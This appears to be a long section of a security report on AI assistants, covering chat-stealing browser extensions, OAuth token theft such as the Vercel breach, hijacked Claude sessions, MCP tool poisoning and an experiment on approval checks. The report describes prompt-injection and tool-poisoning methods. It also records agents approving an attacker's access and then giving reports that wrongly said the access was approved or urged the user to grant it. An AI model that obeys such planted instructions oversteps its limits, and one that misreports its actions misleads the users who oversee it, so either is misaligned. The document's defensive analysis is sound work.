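Google had given the larger extension its "Featured" badge but had withdrawn it by the time The Hacker News reported on the two extensions in January 2026. Both were still available to download at that point. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote on 27 January that they were no longer in the store (*Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users*, 2026).

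A high rating also doesn't show that an extension is safe. TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions* reports that Urban VPN Proxy had more than six million installations and a store rating of 4.7 out of 5 when researchers discovered in mid-December 2025 that it was collecting AI chats. An extension's age doesn't prove much either. Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) reports that LayerX found 17 malicious extensions, some active for over five years, with more than 840,000 total downloads. They were part of a broader campaign that was not limited to chatbots. The extensions that stole ChatGPT accounts had only about 900 downloads, but a stolen account can be worse than a copied chat because the thief may be able to use the connectors attached to it.

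Some extensions collect conversations openly, or at least mention it in their terms. The security company Secure Annex found that Similarweb, which has a million users, and Stayfocusd, which has 600,000, also collected what people typed to chatbots. Similarweb gained this ability in May 2025 but did not add a pop-up explicitly disclosing it until an update on 1 January 2026. Similarweb says it needs the data to analyze web traffic. A user might accept this for ordinary browsing but not for chats about their email.

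Attackers can also turn a safe extension malicious through an update, as Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes. Chrome installs updates automatically. If an update asks for permissions that require a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. But an extension that can already read every website needs no new permission to start reading chats, so the user sees no warning.

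Some operators can change how an extension behaves at any time without changing the code that Google reviewed. Zargarov, in *AiFrame*, describes 30 such extensions with more than 260,000 users, which posed as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or helpers for Gmail. Each extension's window was actually a web page from the operator's server, laid over the page the user was viewing. The server could request the text of the current page, even if that page required a login. It could also request a transcript of the user's speech, although browser permissions might prevent that.

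Several of these extensions also had the "Featured" badge. The operator published the same code under many names, so that if Google removed one extension, the others remained. SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* reports that the original group of 32 extensions is gone from the store. DomainTools, an internet intelligence company, then linked six new extensions to the same operator, including a fake authenticator app. It also found an AI extension that seemed to have returned under a different name.

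### A checking procedure

The check should cover every browser profile in which the user opens an assistant's website, even if the assistant's own extension is installed in only one of them. It takes five steps:

1. **Confirm the publisher.** The user should reach the store page from a link on the assistant company's own website, because a search in the store can also bring up imitations. The publisher's name matters more than the extension's title, which can include "ChatGPT" or "Claude" whoever made it. A sidebar that combines several companies' models usually comes from another developer, who may receive every conversation, so its privacy policy needs as much attention as the assistant's.
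2. **Compare the permissions with the job.** An agent has reason to read and change pages, but a colour picker has no reason to do so on every site. Declining optional "anonymous" analytics is sensible, given what OX Security found behind that request. An extension that changes network requests and can access the assistant's site needs a particularly good reason to stay, since BragJack used that combination.
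3. **Restrict site access.** In Chrome, the details page for each extension offers access on all sites, on chosen sites, or only when the user clicks the extension. A shopping tool can be limited to a few shops, for example. The user should make sure that no unnecessary extension can reach the assistant's website, the mailbox or any other connected account.
4. **Look at the update history.** The store shows the current version and the date of the last update. The user can compare these with the developer's release notes, and look for a change of owner or a revised privacy policy. For the assistant's own extension, the user should look for repairs to known flaws. If the notes don't mention a repair, it is safer to assume that the flaw remains.
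5. **Remove or isolate the rest.** Uninstalling an unused extension is better than leaving it for later. If the user needs one that has broad access, it should stay in the everyday profile, while the assistant gets a profile with no other extensions.

Suppose a user has Claude's extension, an ad blocker, a grammar checker and an old sidebar that offers several chatbots. The sidebar duplicates Claude and can read every page, so the user removes it. The grammar checker needs to read what the user types, which could include prompts to Claude and drafts of private emails, so the user keeps it in an everyday browser profile and runs Claude in a separate one. In Claude's profile, the user can do without an ad blocker or choose one that only blocks requests. Each extension left in that profile should have a purpose that justifies its access.

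The separate profile works only if the user signs out of the assistant's website in the everyday profile. Chat history and connectors belong to the account, so an extension in any profile where that account is signed in could read old conversations or type new prompts. Using the assistant's desktop app for chats about connected accounts avoids this, because browser extensions can't run in it. The user can also open the website in a private window, where Chrome blocks extensions unless the user has allowed them.

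An employer can enforce much of this centrally. Chrome's management policies let an administrator approve extensions by name and block the others on chosen websites, such as the assistant's site and the company's mail. Anthropic also lets administrators on its Enterprise plan limit Claude's extension to approved domains. This limit reduces what a hijacked Claude could reach but doesn't stop another extension from reading the conversation on claude.ai.

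Removing a malicious extension ends its access to the browser but doesn't recover data it has already sent or cancel any account access the user granted its developer through OAuth. The user has to revoke that access separately, and should replace any passwords or keys that appeared in a chat while the extension was installed.

### What the check can miss

The permissions list shows only what an extension is allowed to do, so an ad blocker that just blocks ads can have the same permissions as one that also copies chats. Even reading the code may reveal little if a remote server controls the extension's behaviour, as in AiFrame.

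The procedure can't reveal an undiscovered flaw in the assistant's extension either. Before December 2025, a careful user would have found that Claude's extension came from Anthropic and had permissions that suited its purpose, but would have found nothing in the store about an old CAPTCHA on another company's server. Using a profile with no other extensions would not have stopped ShadowPrompt, which needed only a web page. Keeping sensitive accounts out of that profile would have limited the damage.

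Workplace monitoring may miss an extension that copies chats from a page. Ben Robertson and Guy Katzir of Grip Security, quoted by Security Boulevard, warn that security software on the device and on the network can't detect what happens inside the browser. The copying may look like ordinary browser traffic.

An agentic browser may have extensions that don't appear in its list. Researchers found that Comet had two built-in extensions that users could neither see nor disable, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*. One could run commands on the computer through an interface available to Perplexity's own sites, so an attacker who took control of one of those sites might have been able to install malware. Perplexity disputed the report. Removing every extension shown in Comet's settings would not have removed that interface,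 so a user who wanted to avoid the risk would have had to use another browser.

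## Granting access to a third party and protecting its tokens

A user can remove a suspicious extension, but a connector's tokens are stored on another company's servers, which the user can't inspect. An intruder who copies a token from those servers may be able to use the account without deceiving a model or accessing the user's computer. How much the intruder can do depends largely on the permissions the user approved when connecting the account.

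### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose a user wants an assistant to search their Gmail. A typical grant has six steps:

1. The user clicks "Connect" in the assistant. The assistant's company sends the browser to a Google page, along with the app's client ID, the scopes it wants and the address to which Google should return the user.
2. The user signs in on Google's page, with a second factor if the account requires one. The assistant's company sees neither the password nor the sign-in code.
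3. Google shows a consent screen that names the app and describes the scopes. The user approves or refuses. Some consent screens also let the user untick individual permissions.
4. Google returns the browser to the company's address with a one-time code. The company's server sends Google this code together with a secret that only the company should have, so a stranger who sees the code normally can't use it.
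5. Google gives the server an access token, which lasts about an hour, and a refresh token, which can last until someone revokes it.
6. The server attaches the access token to each request for mail, and Google checks that the scopes cover the request. When the access token expires, the server uses the refresh token to get another, even if the user is asleep.

Access tokens expire quickly, which limits the damage if one turns up in a log file but helps much less if a thief has the refresh token. Google ties each refresh token to one app, so the thief normally needs the app's secret as well. Agarwal, writing for the security company Averlon, notes that apps store users' tokens on their servers to call Google on the users' behalf. An intruder who gets into those servers may find the secret there too.

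An employer can add a check before an employee sees the consent screen. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable the Google connectors before anyone else can connect an account, according to Anthropic. But this covers only the employer's own Claude plan. To stop an employee from connecting a work account to another company's assistant, the administrator has to restrict outside apps in Google Workspace.

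Approving an app doesn't determine which account receives the data. Bold Security describes an "account confusion" risk in Claude's connectors, in which company data can end up in an employee's personal Claude account. Administrators who have approved Claude for company files should therefore check whether employees can connect those files to Claude accounts the company doesn't manage.

### What Gmail's scopes allow

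The table shows some of the permissions an app can request for a Gmail account. It draws on EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, *Google Workspace · OAuth* and Google's *Restricted Scopes*.

| Scope | Read mail | Send mail | Change mail or settings | Google's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, without message bodies | No | No | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | Restricted |
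| gmail.send | No | Yes | No | Sensitive |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Mail, but without permanent deletion | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Mail, including permanent deletion | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.basic | No | No | Basic settings and filters | Restricted |

Some scope names are misleading. The gmail.modify scope allows sending mail, though a user might expect it to cover only filing and labelling. Similarly, gmail.compose allows an app to send drafts as well as write them. None of the narrower combinations in EmailEngine's comparison lets an app move messages, so an assistant that sorts mail will usually hold a token that can also send it.

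A company can leave the "send" tool out of its connector, which stops the model from sending mail even if the token allows it. This helps against prompt injection but not against token theft, because a thief can send requests straight to Google without using the assistant. Confirmation prompts in the assistant have the same limitation. The token's scopes still restrict a thief because Google enforces them.

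Google's categories mostly reflect how closely it reviews an app before allowing it to request a scope. According to Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference*, apps that request restricted scopes need a security assessment, while gmail.send is only "sensitive". A thief who steals a token with only the gmail.send scope can still send a false invoice from the user's real address, even without access to read the mailbox. A stolen gmail.readonly token would let the thief read password-reset messages, though not send email.

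The permission to change mail settings is easy to underestimate because it doesn't expose any messages. A filter created with it could hide a bank's warnings from the user, and would keep working after the user revoked the token. An assistant that only answers questions about mail doesn't need this permission.

Google tells developers to request the narrowest scopes they can, and its *Restricted scope verification* gives the example of an app that only occasionally sends mail, which shouldn't request full access to the mailbox. But developers don't always control what their app requests. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a forum post about the automation tool n8n, a developer needed permission only to send mail and use a calendar. Google also detected requests for reading, modifying and full access, and the developer suspected that n8n was adding them.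 Users should therefore rely on the consent screen, not the product's description, to see what access an app requests.

An app's reach also depends on the rights of the person who signs in. In Microsoft 365, an app that acts for a user can do only what both its scopes and the user's rights allow, according to ad-cloud-sec. For an ordinary employee, this normally limits the app to that person's mailbox and files. If an administrator approves the same scopes, the app may reach much more. Administrators should connect assistants from an ordinary account, and a shared connector should have its own account. Anthropic advises administrators to use a dedicated Google account when setting up a Google connector for a team.

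### Why two-factor login doesn't protect a token

Two-factor login requires something besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. The service checks it only at sign-in, before issuing the cookie or token, so someone who copies either one can usually avoid that check.

Jeremy Kirk, a researcher at the identity company Okta, explains in Infobae's *Cómo evitar que los hackers roben tu cuenta de IA* (2026) that thieves look for session tokens and API keys because they can often reuse them without logging in. Infobae adds that an intruder with a stolen session can stay connected after the user changes the password. To shut the intruder out, the service has to cancel the session or token.

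Two-factor login is still worth having, since it stops thieves who have only a password. It can also protect the user's other accounts from a thief who can read password-reset emails, as long as the second factor doesn't arrive in the same mailbox.

Services can bind a token to a cryptographic key that stays on one device or server, so a stolen copy of the token won't work without the key. Many services still issue tokens that work for anyone who holds them, so users shouldn't assume this protection is in place.

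### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. On 19 April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had reached its internal systems after a break-in at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Context.ai published a statement the same day.

The tool was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai had released in June 2025. It used agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and it could also act in a user's other accounts. Vercel itself was not a customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

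In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer and shut down the servers. In April, using information from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had also likely taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers would not by itself have cancelled the stolen tokens, because Google had issued them and would accept them until they expired or someone revoked them.

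According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved through Vercel's systems and read customers' environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it runs. These often include passwords and API keys. Customers had not marked the variables that were read as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading the value later.

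Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more affected accounts. It worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check its published software packages and found no sign of tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

The table shows where two ordinary precautions could have stopped the attack. The last two columns are inferences from the companies' accounts.

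| Step | How certain it is | Narrower scopes | Administrator approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee granted "Allow All" | Context.ai says this appears to have happened | Would have produced a weaker token | Would have stopped the grant if the administrator refused the app |
| An intruder entered Context.ai's servers | Context.ai confirms it | No effect | No effect |
| The intruder copied the employee's token | Context.ai calls token theft likely | No effect on the theft | No token to copy |
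| The attacker got into the employee's Google account | Both companies report it; Context.ai says a token appears to have been the means | Could have stopped it or limited what the attacker saw | No token to use |
| The attacker entered the employee's Vercel account | Vercel confirms it | Could have stopped it, depending on the method | No Google access to build on |
| The attacker read customers' variables | Vercel confirms it | No effect by this point | No effect by this point |

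Administrator approval would have been the earliest safeguard. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant broad access to the company's Workspace, though Context.ai has an interest in pointing to those settings, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss them. A rule blocking unapproved apps would have sent the request to an administrator first. That review helps only if the administrator checks the scopes and is willing to refuse.

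Neither company explains how the attacker got from Google to Vercel, so it is harder to say how much narrower scopes would have helped. The attacker could, for example, have read a sign-in message in the employee's mail or found a password in a document. A token without access to mail would have prevented only the first. A tool for making presentations might have needed only Google's permission for files that the user opens or creates with the app. That permission would have kept the attacker out of the mailbox and most of the employee's Drive.

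#### What remains unconfirmed

Neither company explains in its bulletin how the intruder got into Context.ai. Trend Micro traces the break-in to an infection with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved credentials, in about February 2026. In an earlier version of its analysis, Trend Micro dated the start of the intrusion to around June 2024, before Context.ai had released the product. The 2026 date fits the known events better, but neither company confirms it in its bulletin.

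The attacker's identity is also uncertain. According to The Hacker News, someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the data for $2 million. The claim is weak evidence because criminals can borrow a well-known name to make a sale more convincing. Borecraft (2026) repeats a finding by Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security that the grant belonged to a Context.ai browser extension that is no longer available, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April mentions only the office suite.

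Vercel estimated that the wider compromise could affect hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations, and published the app's client ID so other administrators could search for it. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the incident a double supply chain attack because the attacker used Context.ai to reach Vercel, then Vercel to reach its customers. Some of those customers had probably never heard of Context.ai, and nothing on their own consent screens would have warned them.

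Arcade, which sells security software for agents, blames the attack on the practice of storing long-lived tokens with broad permissions for many users, which is much older than prompt injection. An intruder who breaks into a company that does this can enter all those users' accounts. Arcade has a commercial reason to stress this, but the events support its point. Both companies describe an attack that didn't require a model to make any mistake.

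#### Salesloft Drift

The 2025 thefts from Salesloft's Drift followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Companies connected Drift, a chat product for sales teams, to their customer records. Attackers stole its OAuth tokens and used them to enter hundreds of customers' systems, according to Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, quoted by SecurityBrief UK. The Vercel employee seems to have connected a tool on their own, but many companies had deliberately connected Drift as a business product, so an approval rule alone would have done less to protect them. Their protection depended more on how much access the tokens gave and how quickly someone noticed the theft.

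### When someone steals the assistant's own session

A thief can also steal the user's session with the assistant instead of the tokens. In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed some Claude users to say that criminals had done this with infostealers, programs that copy passwords, cookies and other credentials from an infected computer. According to the notice, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026), the thieves used the sessions to "access Claude accounts and consume their usage". Some users saw their usage limits refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude.

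Anthropic named five such programs on Windows and one on a small number of Macs. It said phones and tablets did not appear to be involved and it had no reason to connect the malware to Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026). It signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. Signing out cancelled the stolen session on every device, according to the part of the notice quoted by Search Engine Journal. But it didn't remove the malware, which could steal the next session too, so Anthropic told users to clean their computers before changing passwords.

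The notice went only to affected users. When Notebookcheck reported on the thefts, Anthropic had made no public statement and had not mentioned them on its status page. It is therefore unclear how many accounts the thieves used.

Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant in the UK, saw his Claude usage rise from 45% to 55% after he had stopped the services he was running with it. Anthropic told him that someone had used a stolen session key to create tokens for Claude Code, its coding agent, but De Swardt denied that his own systems were the source, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026). Another affected user traced their infection to a pirated game, which supports Anthropic's explanation in that case but doesn't establish what happened in De Swardt's.

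His case also shows that a thief can use one credential to create others. Signing out a browser doesn't necessarily cancel a token made from that session, so a company responding to a theft has to look for stolen sessions and any tokens made from them.

#### Access to the connected services

eSecurity Planet argues that the lost usage may be the least serious consequence. If an employee has connected business tools to an assistant, a thief who takes over the account may be able to reach those tools as well. The thief doesn't need a Gmail token because the assistant's company already has one and will use it for whoever is signed in.

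Anthropic says that Claude retrieves data through connectors only when the user asks for something that needs it, but a thief who has stolen the user's session can make the same requests. The thief can also switch on a connector that the user switched off for a conversation. Old chats may also contain data that Claude retrieved earlier, since Anthropic stores it on its servers.

Infobae makes the same point about Zapier, which links services so that an event in one triggers an action in another. A stolen Zapier session can give lasting access to email, file storage and customer records. The thief could set up a workflow that copies new data on a schedule, without having to steal more credentials.

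None of these reports describes a thief using a stolen Claude session to read connected mail. The known victims lost usage and sometimes money, and Malwarebytes thinks the thieves probably wanted free use of Claude. A user who allows automatic purchases of extra credit could lose more, because the thief can trigger them. But a thief could read the connected mail with just one more request, so users should treat a stolen assistant session as a possible loss of everything connected to it.

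Stolen sessions are easy to obtain. Okta examined a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It found 561 different Anthropic tokens, of which 164 had not expired by that date, and 9,829 Google tokens, of which 9,213 had not expired. Okta counted tokens that a thief could try, so the figures don't show how many would still have worked or how many accounts criminals entered.

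The Google figures also limit the argument, because on many of these computers a thief could try the Google session directly and wouldn't need the assistant to reach Gmail. The assistant's session gives a thief the most additional access when the connected service has never been open on the infected computer. For example, an employee might connect the company's files to a ChatGPT account at work and then use that account on a family laptop.

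Infobae reports that the security company SOCRadar found AI accounts connected to 482 companies in 90 days of stolen records, including ChatGPT or OpenAI sessions at 358 of them. Infobae attributes this to employees who sign up with a work address on a personal device, outside their employer's rules. Claude and Gemini rarely appeared, but SOCRadar doesn't take this as proof that they are safer.

### Dishonest and faulty MCP servers

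An MCP server that stores tokens can cause the same losses as Context.ai if someone breaks into it. It can also do harm more directly, because it provides the descriptions of its tools to the model and receives whatever the model sends to them.

#### Misleading descriptions

The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. A dishonest developer can put an instruction in a description, such as one telling the model to include a private file's contents with every request. This is usually called tool poisoning. The user may see only a short name like "weather", while the model reads the full description.

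The attack resembles one made through a malicious email, but the tool's description enters the model's input whenever the tool is available, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to open a mailbox. One server's description can also mention another server's tools. The description of a weather tool with no access to mail could include instructions for the model to search the user's Gmail and put the results in its next weather request.

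Nothing checks whether a tool's description contains instructions that go beyond using that tool. Software can show the user the full description before connecting, and it can block data from passing between servers without approval. Users can help by connecting a little-known server only in conversations where the model has no access to private accounts.

#### Servers that change after installation

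Reviewing a server once isn't enough if its developer can replace it later. In September 2025, Koi Security reported such a change in postmark-mcp, an independent developer's package that let assistants send email through the Postmark service. Early versions worked as described, but a later update secretly sent a copy of every outgoing message to a server the developer controlled.

The assistant had permission to send mail, and the user had asked it to send the message, so a confirmation prompt would have looked normal. The extra recipient appeared only after the model's request reached the server. A model trained to resist prompt injection couldn't have prevented this, because the attack didn't involve misleading the model.

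Finding the postmark-mcp change required comparing the new version with the old one. An organisation can keep a server on one version and review each update before installing it. Users can't do this with a server that runs on someone else's computers, so they have to trust its operator. The software that connects to the server can still ask for approval again when the tool descriptions change, but the postmark-mcp change would not have appeared in those descriptions.

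An attacker can also redirect the connection to a legitimate server. According to HEAL Security, the security company Mitiga found a way to steal MCP tokens from Claude Code after a malicious software package altered the settings file that lists the addresses of the user's MCP servers. Nothing checked that the address was still the one the user had approved. HEAL Security advises companies to watch the file for unexpected changes, particularly ones that send traffic through another program on the same computer.

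Mitiga reported the attack on 10 April 2026. Anthropic replied two days later that the attack was out of scope because it depended on something the user had already consented to. That distinction is reasonable for deciding which bugs to fix, since malware on a computer can do much other damage, but it leaves users and employers to detect the change themselves.

#### Flaws that mix customers' data

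A server run by an honest operator can still leak data if it is carelessly built. A server used by many companies must identify which customer sent each request and return only that customer's data. If it stores a response for reuse without recording who was allowed to see it, it may send that response to another customer. This is another confused deputy problem, because the server has access to every customer's data and uses that access for the wrong one.

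In June 2025 the project management company Asana took its new MCP server offline after finding a flaw that could have shown one organisation's data to users at another, even without an attack. Narrow scopes would have reduced the amount of data at risk, but they couldn't have stopped the server from returning the wrong customer's records.

Assistants can have similar flaws. eSecurity Planet mentions one in ChatGPT, found by the security company Check Point, that let attackers secretly run tasks in another user's session and retrieve data from that user's connected Gmail. The attackers didn't need a password. The separation between accounts had failed inside the assistant, where neither the user nor Google could have checked it.

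### Questions for a company that will hold a token

A large provider may not give a small customer detailed answers, but its security documents should cover much of this. A start-up that wants access to a mailbox should be able to answer directly.

1. **Which feature needs each scope?** The company should be able to explain every line on the consent screen. If one optional feature accounts for the permission to send or delete mail, the user can ask for a version without it.
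2. **Where are the tokens, and who else has them?** Context.ai's product relied on another company's service to act in users' accounts. A second company like that needs the same scrutiny, and its name should appear in the documents.
3. **What would an intruder need besides the token?** A good answer might describe tokens bound to a key, or encryption keys kept apart from the servers that store the tokens. Saying only that the tokens are encrypted doesn't help much if the same server can decrypt all of them.
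4. **How does the company keep customers apart?** It should check the customer's identity on every request, including requests for stored answers, and test this with accounts from different organisations.
5. **Who reviewed the product, and when?** Google's security assessment for restricted scopes is useful evidence, but it can't vouch for changes made afterwards. The company should say which updates trigger another review and whether customers hear about new tools or scopes in advance.
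6. **Can a stolen login create new access?** The company should ask for a fresh sign-in before anyone adds a connector or creates a token. It should also let users see their active sessions and cancel them together with any tokens made from them.
7. **What happens to the tokens when the product closes?** The company should revoke each one at the service that issued it and then delete its own copy. Shutting down the servers leaves any stolen copy untouched.
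8. **Whom will it tell after a break-in, and how soon?** Context.ai told one customer in March. PebbleFlow, which also sells AI software, criticises it for notifying no other users until Vercel's disclosure in April. Context.ai says it hadn't known about the stolen tokens. A customer should ask for a warning as soon as an intruder has reached any system that stores tokens, even if the company can't yet tell whether the intruder copied them.

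## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

Even narrow scopes usually allow more than a task needs, as in the earlier flight example. An approval step can limit access further by asking the user to approve a specific action before it happens. This works only if the user reads the request, so the step should appear only for actions that could do real harm.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

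To decide whether an action needs approval, a user or administrator can ask whether they could undo it, whether it sends data to someone else, and whether it gives anyone lasting access. The table applies these questions to six common actions.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Does it send data out? | Does it give lasting access? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Yes | No, if the draft stays in the user's mailbox | No | No approval |
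| Sending an email | Rarely | Yes | Not usually | Approve each message |
| Deleting | Yes, until the service empties the trash | No | No | Allow small numbers; block permanent deletion |
| Sharing a file | Only in part, because the other person may keep a copy | Yes | Yes, until the user withdraws it | Approve each file and recipient |
| Paying | Sometimes, with the seller's or bank's help | Yes, usually payment or delivery details | Only if it starts a subscription or saves a payee | Approve each amount and payee |
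| Approving an app | Only in part, because the app may keep what it copied | Yes | Yes | The user does it without the assistant |

Actions that give lasting access need the strictest rule because the harm continues after the task ends, when the user has no particular reason to look for it. In Zenity's attack on Claude's extension, for example, the attacker would have kept access to the user's Drive files even after a password change. Setting up mail filters, forwarding rules and webhooks (addresses that receive an account's events) needs the same rule as approving an app. People rarely do these things, so doing them by hand adds little work.

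Approval rules have to account for who receives the information and how many items are affected, because the same tool can perform actions with very different risks. Adding a private calendar event is much like writing a draft, but adding an outside guest sends that person the event's contents. Moving one newsletter to the trash is harmless, but moving 4,000 messages there could take days to sort out. Google's new confirmations for Workspace agents take these factors into account for file sharing and bulk edits.

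Suppose an assistant files 50 messages, drafts five replies and sends two of them. If it asked for approval of every action, the user would see 57 requests. Under the rules in the table, the user would see only two and would be much more likely to read both.

### When the agent presses the button

An approval protects an account only if a person gives it. OAuth consent screens rely on the account holder to press the button, but an agent in a signed-in browser can press it instead. Hossen's experiment, mentioned earlier, measured how easily an attacker could make an agent do this. The June 2026 tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which controlled a browser through the open-source framework browser-use.

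In the first scenario, where the user wanted only a summary, the agent approved the outsider's access in all 53 runs. The attacker's two-sentence note linked to an access review on another site, which listed the app, the account and the permission. In the second scenario, where the user left the setup tasks to the agent, it registered the attacker's webhook in all 20 runs.

Agents made no unwanted requests in the 92 comparison runs, which used a harmless note. In the first scenario, these runs were an easier test because the harmless page also lacked the link to the review. But the harmless webhook guide kept its link to the settings page, and no agent registered anything there in 20 runs.

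Better wording on the consent screen didn't help. In all 53 approvals, the screen displayed a permission with "privileged" in its name, and in ten of them it also told the reader to review the details first. The written instruction still left 7 of 10 attacks succeeding on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it also kept the agent from completing one of ten approvals that the user had asked for.

#### Checking the request at the service

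Hossen then took the same rule out of the prompt and built it into the service that receives the request. The check has three steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises. For an access grant, the list gives the app and the account. For a webhook, it gives the exact address. A task that asks only for a summary produces an empty list.
2. The agent works as usual. Nothing it reads can change the list.
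3. When a request arrives, ordinary code compares it with the list, and the service refuses anything that isn't there.

The attacker's note again misled the agents, which sent the unwanted request in all 70 attack runs. Some agents tried again after a rejection, for a total of 103 requests, and the service rejected them all. In another 73 runs, the user's task did name the action, and the service allowed it each time.

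A further test showed that the list has to name the account as well as the app. The user authorised access to an account called "Billing Workspace Archive", but the page requested access to "Billing Workspace". Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service blocked it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and declined in all eight of its runs. If the list had named only the app, Claude's approvals would have gone through.

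Hossen's test site had no login. Some real services require users to sign in again or get an administrator's consent before granting sensitive access, which could stop the agent. The main tests also used only two models and one attacker's note per scenario. On a different version of the pages, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none on GPT-5.4. The success rate of 73 out of 73 therefore applies to a prominent, direct note on these pages, and a different attack could succeed less often.

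The check depends on a correct list of what the user has authorised. Hossen's software recognised only the two forms of request used in the tests and treated every other sentence as authorising nothing. A product would have to interpret whatever users type, and would sometimes get it wrong. It would also have to compare the permissions an app requests with the task, which Hossen's version didn't do. A vague request such as "complete any pending setup tasks" authorises no address, so the service would refuse even a legitimate webhook until the user restated the task and included the address.

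The service also needs a way to identify when an agent is using the session and to receive the task without interference from web pages. An organisation that runs agents on its own applications could arrange both. Someone connecting an assistant to another company's service has to wait for that company to build the check.

Blocking the request didn't remove the attacker's message. In 49 of the 53 blocked access grants, the agent's final report listed approving the review as a next step for the user. Two other reports wrongly stated that the access had been approved. None of the reports described the request as outside the task. A user who follows such advice grants the access that the service had just stopped the agent from granting, so an approval recommended in an assistant's summary deserves as much suspicion as one requested in a stranger's email.

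### Why people approve the wrong thing

Most assistants ask the user to approve some actions, but the approvals mean less if they ask too often. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 test tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. Of these, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 at least five. To approve each call properly, the user would have to check values they never supplied, such as an account balance that the agent looked up to calculate a payment. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't keep this up and switch to automatic approval.

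Few studies have measured how often people approve agents' requests. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, and in five of these the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. Participants shared the unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

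The scenarios were invented, so participants had little to lose and may have granted access more freely. But the researchers had first asked them about privacy, and every question included a warning that the assistant might collect too much. People who get a real prompt while working usually have no such preparation. Participants were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive, and withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases even when the task needed them. For obscure data, such as the name of a Slack workspace, they gave unneeded access in 89% of cases. An approval request therefore works better if it makes clear what the data is.

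#### Requests that show the wrong thing

A careful user can still approve an attack if the approval request leaves out an important detail. *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the security company Wiz demonstrated this with six coding agents in July 2026. Wiz put a symbolic link with a harmless file name in a project. Anything written to a symbolic link goes to another file, so an agent that edited this one would change the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer, or the commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal.

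In Wiz's test, Claude Code identified the real target in its reasoning, but its approval box named only the harmless file. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before showing its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, so the user could only undo the change. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Anthropic disputed that this was a vulnerability, arguing that the developer had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It also said that Claude Code had begun in February, before Wiz's report, to warn about links that hide a file's real target. The warning matters more than the argument about responsibility, because a user who sees the wrong file name can't meaningfully decide whether to approve the edit.

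#### One answer for a whole folder

Coding agents often ask for approval when the user opens a project, and that approval then covers much of what happens there. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports on tests by the security company Adversa AI. Claude Code asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with yes as the default. Pressing Enter also let the project start helper programs with access to the user's files and keys. An earlier version had warned users about this and let them trust the folder without the helpers, but Anthropic removed both the warning and the option. Google's Gemini CLI at least listed the helpers by name.

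Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers research that Forever Security, the company behind BragJack, published in October 2026 on the browsers built into five coding tools. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a page in a malicious project could read files anywhere on the computer if the developer asked the assistant to set up the project and then clicked a link it offered. On Forever's test machine, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out without showing anything on the screen. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October.

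Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports and pointed to Workspace Trust, the prompt where the developer chooses whether to trust the project. Anthropic gave Wiz a fuller version of this argument when discussing symbolic links, saying that the developer made the decision, so the product doesn't promise to prevent its consequences. The argument has some merit. A coding tool has to run the project's code, and no tool can make a malicious program safe to run, so at some point the developer has to accept the risk.

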